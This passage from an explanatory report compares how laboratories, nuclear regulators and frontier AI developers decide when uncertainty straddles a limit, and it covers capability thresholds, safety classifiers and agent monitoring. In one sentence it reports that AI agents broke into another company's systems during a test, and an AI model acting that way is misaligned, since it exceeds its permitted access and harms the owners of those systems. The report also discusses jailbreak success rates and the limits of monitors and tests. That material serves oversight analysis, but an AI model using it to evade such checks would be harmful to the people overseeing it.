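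The parties should also settle the decision rule before they see the reading. Otherwise, a supplier with a reading of 48 would choose simple acceptance, and a customer who regretted the purchase would choose a guard band. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, a laboratory that declares whether something conforms must agree on the rule with the customer beforehand, unless the specification already contains one. ILAC explains that the laboratory must also document the level of risk and normally name the rule in its report.

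The Clean Air Act bars the Environmental Protection Agency from changing an area's status from nonattainment to unclassifiable. A state therefore can't escape the stricter requirements by shutting down its monitors and waiting until the existing data are too old to use. But areas that never had enough monitors can remain unclassifiable.

A regulator judging probability bounds needs to check the assumptions as well as the data. Benford and colleagues want assessors to identify dependencies between sources of uncertainty and to list, next to the result, every source they couldn't quantify, because the result holds only under the assumptions made about those sources. They also suggest using probability bounds analysis to check how much uncertainty a supposedly cautious assumption covers. For the pumps, the operator would have to report the upper bound that holds without assuming independence,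 and provide evidence of independence before relying on the lower figure.

It is less clear how well these remedies work in practice, because ILAC recommends or describes most of them but gives no figures on whether they changed the uncertainty that laboratories report. The calculations above show the direction of the incentives, on the assumption that somebody acts on them. A laboratory with many customers also has a reputation to protect, which may matter more to it than what it could gain from one favourable result.

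## What do nuclear regulators do when the uncertainty crosses the guideline?

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for regulators to judge whether a plant is safe enough by counting them. Regulators instead rely on calculated accident frequencies, which are always uncertain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published detailed guidance on comparing these frequencies with numerical guidelines, including what to do when the uncertainty extends past a guideline.

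### The guidelines

*Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. Analysts calculate it by *probabilistic risk assessment*, which models the events that can start an accident and the safeguards that can then fail. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its emergency cooling then fails with a probability of 0.0002, this sequence contributes 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001 a year, or 10 accidents per million reactor-years. The core damage frequency is the sum of the contributions from all such sequences. When the frequency is this low, it is practically the same as the probability of core damage within a year.

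The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when an operator wants to change a plant's design or operation in a way that needs NRC approval. The operator must show that any increase in risk is small. Revision 3 of the guide, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), divides these increases into three regions.

| Increase in core damage frequency (per million reactor-years) | NRC's response |
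|---|---|
| below 1 | considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| above 10 | does not normally consider it |

A second set of guidelines, with figures ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material. The change must also leave enough safety margin and layers of protection, and the operator must monitor its effects.

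The NRC deliberately blurs the boundaries between the regions, so its staff have some discretion. Operators who may approve certain changes themselves don't have this discretion and have to ask the NRC if the result exceeds a guideline.

### Why the NRC compares means

Analysts don't know the failure rates in the model exactly, so they give each one a probability distribution and use Monte Carlo simulation to calculate a distribution for the core damage frequency. The NRC compares the mean of that distribution, rather than an upper bound, with the guidelines.

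The companion report NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), gives the reasons for using the mean. The NRC intended its safety goals to be compared with means, the method is simple, and the mean partly reflects the uncertainty because very high values pull it up. Analysts can also add the means for fires, floods and earthquakes to get a total, which generally doesn't work with percentiles.

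In typical assessments, the mean is between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the analyst's distribution. If the mean equals the guideline, that distribution implies a 20 to 30% probability that the true frequency exceeds the guideline.

Calculating the mean correctly takes some care when several components share the same data. Le Duy, Vasseur and colleagues, in *Representation of parameter uncertainty with evidence theory in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, use the example of two identical valves, where the system fails only if both do. The estimated failure probability p is 0.00021 for each valve. Squaring this gives 0.044 system failures per million demands. But if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for both, so the correct formula is:

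mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

Le Duy and colleagues assume that p follows a *log-normal distribution*, which has a long upper tail, and that its 95th percentile is eight times its median. The mean for the system is then about 0.22 per million, five times the square of p's mean. Drouin and colleagues require operators to account for this effect or show that it is unimportant.

### What the operator does about uncertainty

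Drouin and colleagues distinguish three types of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns numbers such as failure rates. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to model something, such as how a coolant pump's seals behave when their cooling fails. *Completeness uncertainty* comes from risks the model leaves out.

The calculation of the mean takes care of parameter uncertainty. For model uncertainty, the analyst tests whether a different assumption would change the result. Suppose a plant has a total core damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years and a planned change adds 4, which puts it in the middle region. The analyst tests the assumption about the pump seals in two steps:

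1. Set the probability that the seals fail to 1, and recalculate the total and the increase. If neither comes close to a boundary, the assumption can't affect the decision.
2. If the increase comes out at 12, say, replace this extreme value with models that experts consider credible. If the highest result is 5, the assumption still doesn't matter. If one model gives 11, the assumption is "key" and the operator has to deal with it.

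When one assumption affects several components, the analyst has to set all their failure probabilities to 1 together, because the separate effects don't simply add up.

The operator only has to test reasonable alternative models, which are those that experts broadly accept and that have at least as sound a technical basis as the original. A change can therefore pass because nobody has yet developed the model under which it would fail. A probability bound offers more protection because it covers every distribution that fits the evidence.

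For a risk missing from the model, the operator can show that even the worst credible outcome would have a negligible effect. If the result is far below the guideline, a qualitative argument may be enough. Neither approach works for risks that nobody has thought of, so the NRC relies on safety margins for those. The NRC also acknowledges that analysts can't yet explicitly calculate how plant management affects risk.

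If the result might still exceed a guideline, the operator can refine the analysis, often by replacing pessimistic simplifications with more realistic models. The operator can also limit the change. If the assessment doesn't cover fires, for instance, the operator can exclude fire protection equipment from the change. The risk from fire then stays the same, so the gap in the analysis no longer matters.

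Another option is a *compensatory measure*, such as posting a guard to watch for fires while a fire barrier is out of place. The operator has to show that the measure works against the relevant fires. Drouin and colleagues note that a guard can help with slow-growing fires but is useless against a high-energy electrical arc.

Monitoring is an option when nobody can predict how a change will affect equipment. One approach is to assume that the failure rate will rise by some factor, show that the added risk would be small, and then check that the actual increase stays below that factor. This can take a long time. If 50 valves are tested monthly and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing per test, the expected number of failures is 0.6 a year, or 1.8 if the failure rate triples. The chance of two or more failures in a year is 12% at the original rate and 54% at the tripled rate, so one year's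 record is weak evidence either way.

Operators can combine these options. Drouin and colleagues summarise a hypothetical application from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organisation, to let a cooling system stay out of service for seven days instead of three. The first results could have exceeded the guidelines. The results met the guidelines after the analysts removed pessimistic assumptions from the fire analysis and added compensatory measures.

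### What the NRC staff do

The staff decide how closely to examine an application by comparing the mean with the guideline.

| Mean compared with the guideline | Typical review |
|---|---|
| lower by a factor of about ten or more | a qualitative argument about uncertainty may be enough; generally no audit |
| within a factor of ten, but not near the guideline | closer look at earlier expert reviews of the model; audit unlikely |
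| slightly below or slightly above | compensatory measures expected; audit likely |
| clearly above | usually no approval unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

If the mean is slightly above the guideline, the operator can still argue for approval on the grounds that the calculation is pessimistic or leaves out benefits of the change. But the operator has the burden of proof, and the staff may reject the application if they find the justification insufficient.

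The mean determines the row of the table even if the upper end of the distribution belongs in a different one. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, the mean is in the second row and the 95th percentile is in the third, and the staff treat the application as belonging in the second. With a log-normal distribution, the 95th percentile can be up to 3.9 times the mean. An increase with a mean of 3 per million could therefore have a 95th percentile of almost 12, above the guideline of 10.

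A mean in the first row gives much better protection. If the mean is a tenth of the guideline, the true frequency has at most a 10% probability of exceeding the guideline for any distribution, because a higher probability would alone raise the mean above a tenth of the guideline. For a log-normal distribution, the probability is less than 2%. Both figures assume that the mean is correct.

### A middle band is not an undecided verdict

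The NRC's middle region is for increases known to be between 1 and 10 per million, which the NRC considers under a certain condition. A verdict is undecided when the evidence doesn't show which region the increase belongs to. The two are easy to confuse because both fall between a clear yes and a clear no. The following examples use bounds on the increase instead of a mean.

| Bounds on the increase (per million reactor-years) | Result | What could change it |
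|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | middle region | a less risky version of the change |
| 0.5 to 3 | undecided between the lowest and middle regions | more evidence or a less risky version |
| 6 to 20 | undecided between the middle and highest regions | more evidence or a less risky version |

In the first example, a study that narrowed the bounds to between 3.8 and 4.2 would waste money, since the same condition would apply. In the other two, it could settle the case.

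The condition for the middle region can itself be undecided. Suppose the increase is 4 and the total is between 60 and 150. The total has to be below 100, but these bounds allow it to be on either side. The operator would then need better evidence about the whole plant, even though the effect of the change is well known.

A result can be close to a guideline without being undecided. An increase known to be between 8 and 9.5 certainly meets the guideline of 10, but the NRC staff would probably audit the application because the increase is close to the guideline.

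### Attempts to use belief functions

Le Duy and colleagues, from the French utility EDF and the University of Technology of Troyes, tried evidence theory on a case where the NRC's approach would use a mean. A pump that supplies cooling water had been out of service for 72 hours. EDF classes such an event as a *precursor* if it increased the risk by more than 1 in a million, according to this index:

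risk increase = share of operating time without the pump × (core damage frequency without the pump − normal core damage frequency)

Le Duy and colleagues applied the index to one accident sequence with 28 uncertain inputs. EDF's data handbooks give a best estimate and an error factor for each input. Analysts usually fit a log-normal distribution to these figures, but they disagree on whether the best estimate is its mean or its median. Le Duy and colleagues therefore calculated the risk increase under each reading. They then combined the two readings into intervals with probability masses and repeated the calculation without assuming a log-normal distribution.

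| Result | Best estimates as means | Best estimates as medians | Belief functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk increase (in millionths) | 0.22 | 1.06 | 0.18 to 1.51 |
| 95th percentile (in millionths) | 0.82 | 4.00 | 0.56 to 12.9 |
| Probability of exceeding the threshold of 1 in a million | 3.8% | 19.9% | 0 to 27.8% |

If EDF compares means, the event is not a precursor on the first reading but is one on the second. The bounds on the mean lie on either side of the threshold, so the case is undecided. EDF uses this threshold to classify the event, not to limit the plant's total core damage frequency.

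Le Duy and colleagues conclude that decision makers can rely on the bounds, but that conclusion seems too strong. They cut off each input at the ends of a range that normally represents 90% confidence, which excludes more extreme values. They also don't explain how to decide when the bounds straddle the threshold, and they concede that intervals make decisions harder.

*A study on updating belief functions for parameter uncertainty representation* (Le Duy, Vasseur and colleagues, 2011) later showed another problem by simulating ten records of an event with a true rate of 1.2 a year. Le Duy and colleagues turned the 90% confidence interval from each record into a belief function and combined the ten functions with Dempster's rule. The combined bounds excluded the true rate because one of the ten intervals had missed it. This will happen often, since ten independent 90% intervals all contain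 the true value only about 35% of the time. They therefore prefer an updating method that doesn't rely on confidence intervals.

In *Treating Uncertainties in a Nuclear Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Lo, Pedroni and Zio calculated bounds on the core damage frequency from earthquakes. They modelled a simplified plant using earthquake data for a site in Taiwan, estimates of how much shaking 13 structures and components can withstand, and failure rates from industry and plant records. They presented the bounds as a pair of curves and compared them with a conventional calculation but not with a regulatory limit, so they did not judge whether the plant complies.

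Part of the conventional result lies outside the bounds, partly because the bounds use the 5th and 95th percentiles of each component's failure probability, while the conventional calculation uses the mean, which can exceed the 95th percentile in weak earthquakes. For the diesel generator's fuel tank, with shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the study's formulas give a mean failure probability of about 1.4 in a million and a 95th percentile of about 0.2 in a million. A few scenarios in which the tank is unusually weak raise the mean, and the bounds leave most of them out. The upper bound may therefore be too low for weak earthquakes, although Lo and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

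The NRC's 2017 and 2018 guidance still relies on probability distributions and their means. Neither EDF nor Lo and colleagues report that a regulator has adopted belief functions. In 2011, Le Duy and colleagues wrote that their methods first needed review by other risk analysts and further study in industry.

### Means or bounds?

Comparing the mean with the guideline always gives an answer, even when there is little evidence. With bounds, many applications might remain undecided. In the EDF case, the highest possible mean was eight times the lowest, even for a single accident sequence. Lo and colleagues also admit that wide bounds make decisions difficult. An operator with the burden of proof could then have its application rejected even if the change is probably harmless. The mean is also the right figure for estimating how many accidents to expect across all reactors, if the distributions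 are sound.

That condition is the main weakness of means. Le Duy and colleagues point out that analysts use the log-normal distribution largely out of convention. Its mean depends heavily on the upper tail, where data are scarcest. For a log-normal distribution with a median of 1, the mean is about 1.2 if the 95th percentile is 3 and about 8.5 if it is 30. Two experts who agree on the most likely range could therefore give very different means. The mean also does not show how wide the distribution is, or how much data the application is based on.

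A regulator could keep the comparison of means and also ask for the lowest and highest mean that the data allow. If both are on the same side of the guideline, the decision doesn't depend on the choice of distribution. If they are on opposite sides, the operator can use the same remedies as for a key assumption. For EDF's pump, the extra calculation would have shown that the reassuring mean of 0.22 depends on how the analyst reads the data handbook.

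## What do AI developers do when they cannot rule out that a threshold is crossed?

Nuclear regulators compare a calculated accident frequency with a numerical limit. The companies that build the most capable AI models, or *frontier models*, have also set limits for themselves, but most describe what a model can do rather than how probable a disaster is. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards or restrictions. If tests do not settle whether a model has reached it, the case resembles an undecided verdict, except that nobody has calculated lower and upper probabilities.

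### Thresholds without a tolerated probability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

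Neither definition contains a probability, and "meaningful" is not a measurable limit. OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't specify how probable such harm would have to be before the company considered it unacceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. None of the 12 developers expresses the risk it accepts as a combination of probability and severity, and all scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. xAI, for example, specifies a severity (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but no probability. The scores involve judgment, and a company may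 do more internally than it publishes, but it is easy to check whether a framework states a probability. In established risk management, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

A verdict is undecided only when the evidence neither rules out that the model has crossed the threshold nor shows that it has. "Cannot rule out" covers only the first condition, which a clear violation also meets.

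### The main decisions

| Model and date | Threshold | Developer's verdict | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | helping people with basic training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction | could not rule it out | released it with stronger safeguards (ASL-3) |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | abilities that require the next level of safeguards (ASL-4) | ruled out | no further safeguards |
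| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | no definitive evidence, but treated as crossed | released it with High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | treated as crossed, as a precaution | released it with cyber safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | could not rule it out | tightened security and paused part of its development |
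| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | crossed | prepared a release with restricted cyber abilities |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | treated as crossed | kept the ASL-3 safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | making new ones (CB-2) | not treated as crossed | no further safeguards |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds *classifiers*, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

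According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must apply the higher level of protection to a model that reaches the threshold and also to an undecided model, meaning one that it has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) compares three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to be sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better in the tests but did not approach the level of concern. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, co-founder Jared Kaplan says Anthropic wasn't claiming to know that the model was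 risky, only that it was too close to rule this out.

The evidence was mixed. The Stack reports that Anthropic's expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but that both new Claude models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic also ran a controlled trial, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

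Chance can strongly affect results from groups this small. Suppose each group has ten people and their grades, on a scale of 100, have a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups then extends about 19 points in each direction. If the group with Claude did 15 points better, the true effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of 34 points. Ho and Berg also ask, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, whether such tests measure the real danger at all. Even a large trial would leave some doubt, because it would test whether people can write a plan, not whether they can build a weapon.

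### How a test rules something out

Anthropic was more confident about ASL-4, which in biology concerns help for experts who want to develop new threats. To rule out such an ability, developers test the model on a task that is easier than the real one, because a model that fails the easier task will presumably fail the real one too. Passing the easier task is much weaker evidence that the model can do the real one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges this asymmetry. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

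Tests meant to rule out a capability become less useful as models improve. In one test, a model had to write a program that finds near-duplicate entries in a file. Anthropic had decided that a success rate below 20% would help rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, about 33%, and Anthropic declared the test no longer valid for ruling anything out. If this happens to all of a developer's easier tests, the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, even if no test has shown that the model is dangerous.

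For the ASL-4 decision in biology, several tests still worked. In one, models had to design genetic material that was both viable and able to get past DNA suppliers' screening. Every model met one of these requirements, but none met both. In a set of six computational tasks, outside partners had helped set a lower and an upper threshold for each task, with results between them left undecided. Four results were clearly below the lower threshold, the level needed to rule out the ability. On one of the other two tasks, half of the outputs were above the lower threshold. Anthropic discounted some high scores because models could find the answers in the published literature.

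A test of unusual biological knowledge was harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.41, but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. It also warned that comparing each model only with the one before can hide a gradual crossing of the threshold, so it treated this test as weak evidence. The same warning seems to apply to the judgment of an outside expert, who questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been far from ASL-4.

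*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, but ruled out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4 without publishing a definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The company did have tests for the abilities in question, but outsiders couldn't see which safeguards it would have needed if the tests had been inconclusive.

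Anthropic described the ASL-3 decision as provisional and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. More than a year later, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic treats the new model "as having CB-1 capabilities", which could mean either that the model demonstrated those capabilities or that Anthropic couldn't rule them out.

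### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. In its report on the model's tests, *ChatGPT agent*, the company writes that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treats it as High as a precaution. As with an undecided verdict, OpenAI had not shown that the threshold was crossed.

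Some of the evidence came from a ten-question biology test. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. If the questions were a random sample of the relevant biology, four out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%.

The rating triggered safeguards that OpenAI described to Fortune (2025), including refusals of suspicious requests and expert review of conversations that an automated system flags. OpenAI repeated the rating in nearly the same words in *GPT-5*. In February 2026 it extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers.

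*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision on ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical reading of the same report, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had the security controls that a High rating requires. The standard for those controls is also so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.

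Under OpenAI's written procedure, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and can decide that a model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence through a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The 2025 framework has no rule for how to treat the model in the meantime, a gap that the "High" ratings filled.

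### GPT-6 Astra

Under the 2025 framework, the default for a Critical model is much stricter. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or devise and carry out an entire new attack given only a general goal.

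On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did with access to tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

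OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more details. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for more secure environments, although some training continued. OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to Astra and to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

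The new monitoring system has its own rule for undecided cases. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say the threshold had been crossed. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones from the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Astra did much better on them than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer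 through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

The definition requires "many" critical systems, and these examples cover only a few, so the designation still involved judgment. But a working attack on an unknown flaw is direct evidence of ability. Developers can test for it safely on their own computers, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could produce a biological weapon. This is probably part of why OpenAI settled Astra's status within 25 days, while ratings in biology remain precautionary.

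### Safeguards in place of a halt

OpenAI continued some work on Astra both before and after designating it Critical. While the model's status was undecided, OpenAI paused the work that failed the new security requirements. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the Critical designation, on the grounds that the new requirements were in place. After the designation, it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

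This is consistent with the framework if the new requirements amount to the missing Critical standard. An outsider can't easily check whether they do, because the 2025 version doesn't include one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August it still described the revision as future work.

In the other cases, developers who treated a threshold as crossed never delayed a release until the doubt was resolved. When the verdict is undecided, an American food additive stays off the market, while a batch of European food can stay on sale. An AI model in the same position goes on sale with safeguards. The developer is like the well operator who fits a filter without waiting for the laboratory result. This is sensible if the safeguards work, and it shifts the question from what the model can do to how strong the safeguards are.

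The evidence on safeguards can be inconclusive too. OpenAI's advisory group has to be "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk before it recommends a release, so doubt about them counts against release. But OpenAI's framework sets no success rate that would justify that confidence. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable requirement, such as a maximum share of successful *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

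Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of getting through at least once. Attempts are probably not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of defence, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. Without a required success rate for the whole system, however, nobody can tell from the 91.5% refusal rate whether the improvement is sufficient.

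Precaution can also burden legitimate users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards may slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic, too, considers it inevitable that its classifiers will sometimes block legitimate content. Treating every doubtful model as dangerous therefore has a drawback for the company, though a much smaller one than a halt would have.

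The cost of the required safeguards may affect how readily a company admits doubt. Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model before it knew whether the model would need them, so saying that it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold required little extra work. Saying the same about ASL-4 would have been far more expensive, because the company had not yet specified the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's published test results do support different conclusions for the two levels. But the company itself decided when the evidence was good enough, and it had a strong commercial reason to rule out ASL-4.

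### Pausing when competitors don't

Few companies have made a firm promise to stop. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score for such commitments, 50%, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and eight others got 25% or less. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Meta's commitment applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a model once a competitor has released a similar one.

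An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

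The older version already contained an argument for such a change. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add only a little to the total risk, so it might lower its requirements. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, but it requires OpenAI to confirm that the other model exists, announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

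Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could gradually weaken standards across the industry, since each company can point to the others and each step may look small. The argument from competition is also weaker for an undecided model than for one with a known ability, because it depends on the danger already existing elsewhere. A developer that can't tell what its own model can do will usually know even less about a rival's.

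### What the law adds

Laws on frontier AI have begun to refer to company frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues describe two examples. Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

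OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework. It also commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. A safety margin works like a guard band, but OpenAI doesn't specify how wide the margin is.

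As an example of such a margin, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This is the closest the document comes to a default for undecided cases, but it describes past decisions and doesn't commit OpenAI to repeating them. If OpenAI released its next such model without extra safeguards, a Californian prosecutor would have to argue that the company had broken its more general commitment to appropriate margins. That case would be much easier to make if the document said OpenAI will treat such models as crossing the threshold.

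The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases. Astra was still in development when OpenAI paused part of its training. The requirement to halt development of a Critical model comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can revise and which OpenAI says goes beyond what the law requires.

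## Could AI risk be judged against a probability limit in this way?

A verdict on an AI model would require a tolerated probability, and a lower and an upper probability to compare with it. Developers' thresholds provide none of these. Researchers have started working on the lower and upper probabilities. One proposal is to ask experts for them directly, while other projects calculate step by step how much damage AI could cause.

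### Certainty for, certainty against and ignorance

People who argue about AI catastrophes often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes replacing this figure with three that add up to one:

- C, the certainty that the catastrophe will happen;
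- N, the certainty that it won't;
- I, ignorance.

Belief in the catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The triplet [C, N, I] for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the belief is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, which is C ÷ (C + N).

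Many triplets produce the same single probability. In a study that Lohn cites, a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25. That figure could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from somebody who thinks they know all the relevant facts, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from somebody who knows almost nothing. A sceptical group in the same study said 0.001. Lohn shows that the two groups could even have the same belief, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know.

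He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He doesn't set a limit for the answers. The tolerated probability of 0.10 used for the well can show how a limit would work, although a regulator would presumably choose a far lower one for extinction. At 0.10, the first reading of the concerned group's answer is a violation. The second, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.997, is undecided.

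### Two experts, three verdicts

Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. An analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and choose a rule for combining the two assessments. If the tolerated probability is 10%, the verdict can be comply, violate or undecided, depending on these choices.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Verdict at 0.10 |
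|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 | violate |
| certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 | comply |
| certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 | undecided |

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1. Multiplying the two experts' ignorance gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, the part that supports neither outcome. The other 0.32 is belief in the catastrophe.

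If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives four combinations.

| | B: catastrophe, 0.20 | B: no catastrophe, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 (conflict) |
| A: no catastrophe, 0.85 | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. A catastrophe can't both happen and not happen, so *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, giving a belief of 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.29) = 0.042. No ignorance remains, so the plausibility is also 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance instead, so the belief stays at 0.03 and the plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Lohn thinks Yager's rule may be more suitable when experts contradict each other because they are partly ignorant.

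Dempster's rule gives a verdict of "comply", which is odd because each expert's estimate alone would give "violate". The rule treats any figure below one half as evidence against a catastrophe, and two independent pieces of such evidence are stronger than one. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same 0.042, but this holds only for someone who thought a catastrophe as likely as not before hearing the experts. If that person and both experts had all started from a probability of 10%, both experts would have raised it, and Bayes' theorem would combine their estimates into about 28%.

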